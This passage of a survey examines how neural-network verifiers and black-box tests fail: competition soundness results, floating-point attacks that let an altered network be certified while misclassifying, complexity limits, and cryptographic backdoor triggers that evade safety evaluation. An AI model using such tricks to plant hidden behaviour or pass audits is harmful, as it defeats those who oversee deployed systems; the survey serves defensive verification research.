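| Sensitive to precision | 1 of 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Sensitive to order, easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive to order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Sensitive to order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

No tested verifier was sound for every deployment. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, because their theorems show that the methods offer no guarantee there.

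The failure on the hardest network is easier to discount, because that network never gave its wrong answers in any of the eight environments. The researchers reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should cover them all. The failure on precision is more worrying, since both formats are in everyday use. But each configuration worked at one precision while the network gave its wrong answers at the other. The result therefore shows that a certificate computed at one precision may not hold at another, but not that a verifier matched to the machine's precision would have failed.

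The same experiments included an older altered network, which Zombori and colleagues designed in 2021 to exploit numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. Of the eight configurations that returned a result for this network, three wrongly certified pictures. The fault here is in the verifier's own arithmetic, so making the verifier match the deployed machine would not correct it.

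### Questions with known answers

A false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists has no such simple check. The organisers of VNN-COMP generally do not know the right answers in advance, so a tool that returns "true" for a false property loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

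The 2026 results for small vision transformers, reported by Ladner and colleagues, show why unsound verifiers can be hard to detect. The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, returned "true" for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT's answers may all be right, but a program that always answered "true" would have earned the same full score. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

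Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a benchmark called SAT ReLU to test verifiers against known answers. He generated 100 logical formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables, half of which can be made true by some assignment of values. He then converted each formula into a network with one hidden layer that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be true. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 questions correctly. PyRAT answered 89, all correctly. SuperSimple, a simple baseline tool, answered 65 correctly but received 14 penalties.

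SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. In the 2025 version, every property was false, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version has 60 questions:

| Tool | Accepted proofs | Valid counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
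| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner across the whole competition, but it found none here. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a property is true. SuperSimple and CORA avoided penalties by giving no answer when they could not settle a question, as a sound but incomplete verifier should.

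Across the main track in 2026, the organisers recorded 1,135 penalties. The published totals combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. A wrong verdict of "true" is far more dangerous than a faulty counterexample attached to a correctly reported failure, which does not certify anything unsafe. One new tool, Agate, received 955 of the penalties, and its developer reports that a late bug in the code for processing counterexamples made them invalid. NeuralSAT received 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on a sentence-classification benchmark. ACT received 10. α,β-CROWN received only the one on SoundnessBench, and Vibecheck received none while settling 3,108 questions. These good records show only that nobody refuted the proofs, since no one checked each proof separately.

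### Counterexamples close to the limit

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, which the organisers had not seen in earlier competitions. An input that violated the specification on one machine might satisfy it on another, so the team published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

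| Tool | Penalties with no tolerance | Penalties with a tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance raised the total from 62 to 495 and reduced the number of accepted proofs by the same 433. Of those lost proofs, 382 came from SobolBox, which samples the network's outputs and whose developer describes its "true" answers as unsound. The other 51 came from tools that are meant to be sound, and some may have been correct for the specification as written. For example, if an output must stay below 1 and its highest value is 0.9999995, the property is true, but a tolerance of one millionth counts that value as a violation.

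Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 because a tolerance changes the problem the tools are solving. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification's limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the specification with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the input gets full points, but the tools that claimed a proof keep theirs.

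Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both get 10 points. This scoring is reasonable for a competition because it doesn't penalise entrants for another machine's rounding. Someone deciding whether to deploy the network would still need to know which answer applies to their own machine. The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so it cannot settle such cases for every implementation.

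### Attacks and accidents

Accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% because someone had altered the network to make this happen, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the same fall. An attacker would also need to know something about the machine that will run the network. A company that trains, verifies and runs its own network has little reason to worry about this unless it distrusts its own staff. A hospital that receives a network and a certificate from an unknown supplier has more reason to worry, because a verifier can certify an altered network as readily as an unaltered one. The 2021 network that exploits errors in optimisation software would also have to come from a deliberate attacker.

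Attackers may not always need to alter the network. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Shanmugavelu and colleagues that changing only the order of operations on the deployed machine can produce adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to make a network give a wrong answer).

Verifier bugs and disagreements between machines near a limit need no attacker at all. Nor do rounding errors in a network's basic functions. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, which divides x by |x| + 1. Some networks use it as a cheaper substitute for sigmoid functions, which squeeze any number into a fixed range. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In single precision:

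1. For x = 15, the machine computes 15/16 = 0.9375.
2. For x = 15.00000286, it needs 16.00000286 as the denominator. The format cannot hold that number, so the machine rounds it up to 16.00000381.
3. The denominator is now slightly too large, and the result is 0.93749994, which is lower than before.

A proof that SoftSign never decreases is therefore correct for the ideal function but false for the program. An error this small will rarely affect a patient or a passenger. If a controller is certified to keep a drug's concentration 5% below the toxic level, an error in the eighth digit of one calculation makes no practical difference. Small errors matter more when the specification has no margin, and they can build up over many layers. Some specialised chips also use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which round much more coarsely. Small numerical faults can have large effects. Manino and colleagues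 note that conversion errors in ordinary software have destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Verifiers for ordinary software already analyze floating-point operations in languages such as C. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems with known answers. The problems range from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems and incorrect ones on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

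The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Part of the difficulty is that functions such as tanh depend on the mathematical library installed on the computer, but giving the tools explicit code for these functions did not visibly improve their results. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark was released. The newer version, released in late 2025, has had a smaller effect. This method is aimed at the right target, the running code, but for now it works only on very small pieces of it.

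Fixed-point arithmetic would remove the dependence on order. It stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/1024. Adding two numbers is exact as long as the total stays within range, and the rounding error in a multiplication has a known limit. If these limits keep every output score within 0.01 of its exact value, a proof that the winning score leads every other by more than 0.02 also guarantees that the running network picks the same winner. Szász and colleagues mention 2023 fixed-point work by Lohar and colleagues as a route to verification that is sound in practice, but they did not test it.

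A third option is to keep floating point and hold the computing environment constant. The theorem described earlier implies that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the verifier reproduces the machine's order of operations, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues expect that practical verifiers will have to make such strong assumptions, but they have not built one. A small controller that handles one input at a time on a single processor might satisfy these assumptions. Satisfying them would be much harder for an online service that runs on GPUs and groups requests into batches of varying size. Even the small controller would need a new proof if a software update changed the order of additions.

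None of these three remedies catches bugs in the verifier. To catch them, a verifier can output a formal proof with its answer for an independent program to check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) uses Marabou, a verifier that already does this. Marabou's proof is a tree of the cases it split the problem into, and the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Storing the tree takes a lot of memory, and Marabou also has to turn off some time-saving techniques that the proof format does not support.

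Elboher and colleagues propose shortening these proofs by merging neurons that have similar bounds. The merged network is smaller, and its outputs are ranges. One proof would show that these ranges contain everything the original network could produce, and another that the smaller network satisfies the specification. Together they imply that the original network satisfies it too. The paper describes the method as work in progress and leaves a full implementation and evaluation for later.

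Both the 2025 and 2026 competition reports list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. Such proofs would also strengthen the argument for the vancomycin controller, which relies on a solver's unchecked result. But a checker would still be confirming a theorem about real numbers. If a network classifies digits correctly in exact arithmetic but misclassifies them in single precision, a proof that it classifies them correctly can pass every check and still not hold for the running code.

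## Theorems on what no verifier or test can establish

Better engineering could remove the bugs and rounding problems described in the previous section, but computer scientists have proved that some other obstacles cannot be overcome by any method of a given kind. Some of these theorems concern limits on computation. They show that a verifier with full access to a network still cannot work out the answer in a reasonable time, although faster computers help. Others concern limits on information, and show that a tester who sees only a system's answers cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one, no matter how much computing power is available. Access to the network's weights helps in that case.

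### Why exact verification is slow in the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) builds on this result to make the broader argument discussed below. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would yield such a method for every problem in NP, which would prove that NP equals P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

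Verification here means searching for an input that breaks the specification. Someone who claims that such an input exists can list the units it activates. With the active units fixed, the network is linear, and a standard fast method can check whether any input that activates exactly those units breaks the specification. The problem is therefore in NP.

To show that it is among the hardest problems there, a proof can translate a known NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". One translation works like this:

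1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. The clause "p or not q or r" becomes 1 − ReLU(q − p − r). This equals 0 when q is 1 and both p and r are 0, which is the only assignment that makes the clause false. It equals 1 for the other seven assignments.
3. Each variable x also contributes a penalty, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
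4. The output y is the sum of the clause terms minus the sum of the penalties.

If there are m clauses, y can reach m only when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The specification "y is always less than m" therefore holds exactly when no assignment satisfies all the clauses. A verifier that was sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network would solve 3-SAT quickly, so P would equal NP. The SAT ReLU benchmark from the previous section uses a similar translation.

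If P and NP differ, the theorem rules out a method that is exact and fast on every network. It doesn't rule out tools that settle 94% of the questions in a competition, incomplete tools that sometimes answer "unknown", or training that makes a network easier to verify. It also doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify.

### Undecidability and finite machines

H. G. Rice proved a broader theorem in 1953 that rules out slow methods as well as fast ones. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. The theorem applies to programs that run on an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

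The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a procedure to decide whether any given program answers "yes" to every input. Given any program P, they could write a new program that ignores its input, runs P until it stops, and then answers "yes". The new program answers "yes" to every input if P stops, and never answers if P runs forever. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore decide whether P stops, which is impossible to do for every P.

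Under certain idealised conditions, transformers can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them. Deployed models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, and Agarwal acknowledges that the theorem does not cover such models. If a model reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^4,699 inputs of full length. Someone with unlimited time could run the model on every possible input and settle any question about its answers. The problem is therefore decidable, although no computer could ever finish the job. For real systems, the practical obstacle is the amount of computation that exact verification requires, not undecidability.

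Rice's theorem also rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove that a specific program has a specific property, even on the idealised computer, and they often do.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness leaves open how slow the worst cases have to be. Many growth rates lie between n^50 steps on a problem of size n, which counts as polynomial, and 2^n steps, which does not. For more than two decades, researchers filled this gap by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Lance Fortnow defines in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

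In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is a polynomial factor times 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that proof with no human input. Both algorithms can also count the assignments that satisfy a formula, and both results have versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

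Lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their support. One of Fortnow's examples is the bound that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph of n points takes time exponential in n. Any argument that verifying a network with n unstable units must take 2^(cn) steps would also lose its support if its proof assumed ETH. The stronger hypothesis, SETH, implies ETH and so is false too.

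The NP-completeness of verification does not depend on ETH. The translation from 3-SAT still works, and the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

The algorithm will not make verifiers faster either. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a formula with a million variables would be about 967,000, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every assignment. The actual algorithm does not achieve even that saving on any input a computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through its parameter choices and found that it tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm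 will beat the method that practical SAT solvers use, which learns from each dead end which combinations to skip. NeuralSAT, one of the verifiers described earlier, works on the same principle.

### What answers alone cannot rule out

So far the verifier has been able to read the network, but many evaluators can't. A customer, a regulator or an outside researcher may only be able to send inputs to a system and read its answers.

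*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) works out what a tester can learn from a system's inputs and outputs while assuming nothing else about the system. It divides requirements into obligations, which a system meets by showing certain behaviour, and prohibitions, which it meets by never showing certain behaviour. Black-box tests can verify obligations but not refute them, and can refute prohibitions but not verify them. For example, seeing a toy fortune-telling ball answer "ask again later" once verifies that it can give that answer, but no number of shakes can verify that it never gives some other particular answer.

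Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence rests on the huge number of possible inputs. Torabi Dashti and Basin's theorem holds even for infinitely many tests, because a system may act differently the next time it receives the same input. A tester who sees 0 in reply to 0, and 1 in reply to 1, cannot conclude that the system returns its input, or even that it always gives the same reply to the same input. Chatbots can vary in this way because they usually choose their words partly at random. This variation also explains why showing that a system can do something requires such different evidence from showing that it cannot.

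Knowledge from outside the tests changes what they can establish. If a tester knows that the system is deterministic, trying every input once shows whether it has a given behaviour. Torabi Dashti and Basin also note that analysing a program's source code, which is not a black-box test, can show that a behaviour is absent.

### Failures hidden in a short interval

Determinism helps only if the tester can try every input. Wu and colleagues prove how badly a tester can do with fewer tests. Inputs are strings of n bits, and the system either passes or fails on each one. The evaluator wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, and may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. The system can be any circuit up to a certain size, and that size only has to be a fixed multiple of n. Theorem 3.10 states that if the number of queries T satisfies

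T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

then no evaluator can succeed with probability 2/3 or more on every system in the class.

The proof sets up a guessing game:

1. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the system has no failures. On tails, it fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place.
2. If the failures exist, the chance that any of the T queries lands on one is at most T(2M + 1)/2^n, which is at most 1/4.
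3. An evaluator who has seen only passes must name a number. If the number is M or less, it is too low by more than M whenever the failures exist and the queries missed them. The probability of this is at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
4. If the number is greater than M, it is too high by more than M whenever there are no failures, which has probability 1/2.

Either way, the evaluator is wrong with probability at least 3/8, above the permitted 1/3. Basing each query on earlier answers does not help, because as long as every answer is a pass, the evaluator learns nothing about where to look next. The bound also applies to randomly chosen queries, since it holds for every fixed strategy and therefore for any mixture of them.

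With 40-bit inputs and M = 1,000, T can be about 137 million queries under the theorem. That many queries cannot reliably distinguish a system with no failures from one with 2,001. They cover only about one in 8,000 of the 1.1 trillion possible inputs.

A claim about averages fares much better on the same evidence. If 137 million queries drawn at random all pass, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 45 million fails. This bound is correct and may be good enough for many uses. It still leaves room for about 24,000 failing inputs, and it says nothing about which inputs they are. Somebody who can choose what to send to the system may be able to find them. (Wu and colleagues also derive how many samples an evaluator needs to estimate average performance in several environments at once, which belongs with the statistical certificates in the next section.)

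The theorem is about Boolean circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and transformers. For the hidden interval, the extension to ReLU networks is easy. Let v be the whole number that the input bits spell out, which is a weighted sum of those bits. Then

ReLU(v − a + 1) − ReLU(v − a) − ReLU(v − b) + ReLU(v − b − 1)

equals 1 when v lies between a and b inclusive, and 0 for every other whole number. Four hidden units are therefore enough to defeat 137 million queries. But anyone who can read the weights of this network can see a and b immediately, and a verifier has at most 16 combinations of active units to check. The network is almost impossible to test and trivial to verify.

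### Contexts that are rare in testing and common in use

The hidden interval stays rare in use if people choose inputs evenly. Failures would be more dangerous in a context that testers seldom try and users often meet. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies a model that behaves safely except when a triggering condition holds. The condition holds for a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of inputs in use. Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average harm between triggering inputs and ordinary ones.

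Suppose an evaluator draws m test inputs at random and estimates the average harm in use. For a safe model or for an unsafe one that resembles it, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the chance that every test misses the trigger. When that happens, the safe and unsafe models give the same answers, so the evaluator must estimate the same level of harm for both, although the true levels differ by δL.

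In one of Srivastava's examples, someone in a snowy region buys a self-driving car that testers have rarely driven in snow. Suppose that one test drive in 1,000 takes place in snow, the owner drives only in snow, and the car always fails there. After 100 random test drives, the expected error is at least 0.22. Testers would need 2,996 drives for a 95% chance of at least one in snow, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

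The first bound assumes that evaluators draw their tests from a fixed distribution, so it matters mainly when nobody knows what the trigger is. Evaluators who know the trigger can test for it directly. Srivastava therefore proves a second bound for evaluators who choose each query freely. It assumes the triggering inputs are scattered so unpredictably that every query, however chosen, has the same chance ε of hitting one. The expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound is much weaker, since with ε at one in 1,000 it can never exceed 0.00025. Srivastava also points out that inputs scattered in this way are on average as rare in use as in testing, so the construction cannot represent a danger that is rare in tests but common in use.

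Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger both unfindable and common. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. The model receives pairs (x, π) and misbehaves when f(π) = x. Whoever holds the key can make every input in use a trigger by producing the matching π for each x, but a random pair of n-bit strings matches with probability 2^(−n). The theorem also requires that the evaluator cannot compute f, since otherwise they could pick any π and calculate the matching x.

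Even with that condition, the proof has a gap. One-way functions are hard to reverse at random points, but an evaluator may still know a few matching pairs. RSA, the best-known function of this type, always maps 1 to itself, so the pair (1, 1) would set off the trigger. A pseudorandom function, whose outputs nobody can predict without the key, would not have this weakness.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no efficient method can detect. According to Srivastava, their construction uses pseudorandom functions, which exist if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The refutation of ETH does not undermine the assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time attacks, because the new 3-SAT algorithm does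 not run in polynomial time. Breaking one cipher would not refute it either, as long as some other function remained hard to reverse. The result applies to deliberate sabotage. Ordinary training involves no secret key and is unlikely to produce cryptographically hidden behaviour by accident.

Srivastava also calculates what an evaluator could gain from a probe, a program that reads a model's internal values and reports whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time in both directions, about 61,700 random inputs from real use, and as many from testing, are enough to estimate the harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But by the same inequality Srivastava uses, an evaluator who could score the model's answers would need only about 740 random inputs from real use, and no probe. Before deployment, the evaluator lacks a sample of real use, and a probe doesn't supply one.

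### Testing a training method

Developers retrain models on new data, so they often want to certify that their training method reliably produces good models, as well as that a particular model is good. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, show that certifying the method is a different and much harder problem. The risk of a fitted model is its average error on new data. The risk of an algorithm is the average of that risk over all the training sets the algorithm might have received.

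The tester has N data points and wants to know how the algorithm performs when trained on n of them. The tester may run the algorithm any number of times, on real or invented data, and examine every model it produces, but may not read the algorithm's code. The test must also be valid without assumptions about the algorithm or the data distribution, meaning that whenever the risk is τ or more, the test certifies a lower risk with probability at most α. The theorems require infinitely many possible data points, because otherwise a tester with unlimited time could try every training set.

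If errors can be arbitrarily large, no valid test has more than an α chance of certifying any algorithm, however good. Tossing a suitably biased coin would do as well. If errors have a maximum size, the result depends on the ratio N/n. When the worst possible model is wrong about everything and N is large, the chance of certifying an algorithm with true risk R is at most about

α × (1 + (τ − R)/(1 − τ))^(N/n).

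Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that an algorithm's error rate is below 10%. Even if the algorithm is perfect (R = 0), the chance of success is at most about 6% with twice as much data as one training run uses, and about 14% with ten times as much. Success becomes certain only at around 29 times as much.

The limit exists because the algorithm might behave differently on the next training set, and each training set used gives only limited evidence about that. A simple test nearly reaches the limit. The tester splits the data into 29 separate batches, trains one model on each, and tries each model on a single fresh example. If the true error rate were 10% or more, the chance that all 29 models are right would be less than 5%. Reusing the data through cross-validation or resampling, as statisticians usually do, cannot do much better.

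This limit is serious for large language models because developers train them on as much data as they can get. Luo and Barber agree that a company can easily test its finished model on examples it held back. But it cannot certify the training method by testing unless it has enough fresh data for dozens of complete training runs. A certificate for this year's model therefore does not carry over to next year's, even if the company changes only the data.

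Luo and Barber prove that the same bound holds even for stable algorithms, whose results barely change when one training example is removed. The exception is an algorithm so stable that different training sets yield models with practically the same risk, in which case testing one model amounts to testing the algorithm. A tester also cannot easily confirm that an algorithm is stable, since Kim and Barber (2022) established limits of the same kind on such tests in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*. People usually know that an algorithm is stable because they understand how it works. Nearest-neighbour predictions, for example, are stable because removing one data point affects only the predictions near it.

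### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal combines limits on computation and information into a trilemma about certifying alignment, defined as a score for a system's behaviour over all its possible inputs. According to the trilemma, no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where "tractable" means finishing in time polynomial in the number of parameters. Any two are possible together. An exact solver is sound and complete but may be slow. Bound propagation is sound and fast but leaves some good systems uncertified. A program that always answers "aligned" is fast and complete but unsound, because it certifies every system, good or bad.

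The computational half of the argument is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. If P and NP differ, no sound and complete verifier for these networks can be tractable, which is enough to establish the trilemma for them.

The statistical half of the argument is meant to hold independently of the other half, even if P equalled NP. A tractable procedure can run the system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same answers on all of them. The procedure must therefore give the same result for both, so it either certifies the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one.

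The argument fails at the word "therefore" because Agarwal's own definition gives the verification procedure the system itself, and two systems that agree on every tested input can have different parameters. In the paper's running example, a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when its input x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal observes that the systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input below 0.04 or above 0.06, so queries in those ranges cannot distinguish them. But a verifier that has been given the system can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is a sound and complete procedure and about as fast as possible.

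The statistical limit therefore applies only to black-box tests. If P equals NP, a verifier with access to a ReLU network's weights could decide in polynomial time whether the network meets any given linear specification over a bounded region.

An experiment in the same paper also counts against it. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square, then applied interval arithmetic to parts of the square. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of it. Each region contains infinitely many points, and the method certified them from the weights, not from a sample of answers. For the whole square, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. Loose bounds are the more likely explanation for this low figure, though Agarwal treats it as the gap that the statistical theorem predicts. Each hidden unit switches on along a straight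 line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact verifier could check the whole square almost instantly.

Agarwal advises that a safety claim should state which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs and specification it covers, and what it does not cover. This advice does not depend on the faulty half.

### How structure can restore certification

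All the theorems in this section concern the worst case over a class of systems. They show that every method fails on some member of the class, which is usually very broad, such as all ReLU networks, all circuits up to a certain size, or all learning algorithms. Someone who knows more about the system can work with a narrower class, where the worst case may be mild.

Agarwal's threshold example illustrates this even for black-box tests. A tester who knows that the system has a single threshold θ can query it at x = 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05, so the system is aligned. An output of 0 means θ is 0.05 or more. This one query gives the right verdict unless θ is exactly 0.05.

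Wu and colleagues give a more striking case. Suppose a system's failures are known to follow a parity function, meaning that it fails when an odd number of bits in some fixed subset of the input are 1. Nobody knows which bits are in the subset. If the subset is empty, the system never fails. Otherwise, flipping any one bit in the subset turns a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. The inputs therefore form pairs with one failure in each, and the system fails on exactly half of them. Twenty random tests would then have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding no failure. For 40-bit inputs, knowing that failures follow a parity function reduces the number of queries needed from well over 137 million to 20.

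The same tests accomplish more here only because the evaluator already knows that the system fails either never or half the time. Twenty passes could not have established that fact, because the system with 2,001 hidden failures would almost certainly pass the same twenty tests. The knowledge has to come from the system's design, training or weights. A developer may have access to all three, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts has none unless the developer provides them.

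## Certificates from statistical tests

An auditor who can only send prompts can still bound a system's average failure rate. The auditor must draw the test inputs independently from a stated distribution, judge each answer correctly, and test a system that stays the same throughout. The mathematics is well established, so disputes over statistical certificates are mostly about whether testers have met these requirements.

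### The basic certificate

Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of the inputs in some distribution, and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance of exactly k failures follows the binomial formula

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. After seeing k failures, the tester wants an upper bound on p. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only α. Whatever the true failure rate, a tester who follows this procedure gets a bound that is too low with probability at most α.

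All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. When no test fails, setting this equal to α gives the bound p = 1 − α^(1/n). For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.6%. A single failure would raise it to 0.95%.

The formula does not hold if the tests are not independent. Suppose the 500 tests consist of 50 questions in ten wordings each, and the system always gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong. The 500 tests then provide no more information than 50 would, and the correct bound is 5.8%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study a milder form of dependence, in which one failure changes the chance that the next run fails.

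Selective reporting also invalidates the bound. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If a developer runs 20 such batches, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the developer could report only that one.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers usually describe the reliability of a continuously running system by its failure rate λ per hour. If the rate is constant, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), so ruling out a rate of λ with 95% confidence takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. The best-known target in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating it by testing would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

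The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They concluded that no method then available could show that complex software met such a target before it had been in use for a very long time. The aviation software standard of the day avoided the problem by prescribing good development practice instead of setting a numerical limit for software errors.

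Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for a slightly different target, a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A system with that failure probability would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one.

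They also examined whether developers could save time by extrapolating from bugs already fixed. In one experimental program, removing six bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each later bug takes longer to appear, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time.

Systems that act rarely are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait falls to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system might fit this description, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 demands without a failure can support a claim at that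 level.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but argued that the doubt then concerns the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a dangerous situation, billions of simulated hours will not reduce that chance. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit, because what testers can demonstrate depends on the system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

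### Evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know that its design is simple, or that similar products have worked for years. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. It represents the assessor's initial beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it as results come in.

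Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much this helps. In the simplest version of their model, the prior has one adjustable number, b, the assessor's median estimate of the time to the first failure. After t hours without a failure, the median becomes b + t. An assessor who knows nothing has b = 0 and needs a billion failure-free hours to reach a median of a billion. To reach a median of one million hours after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, an assessor must start with a median of 999,000. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior, so the assessor has to justify the prior.

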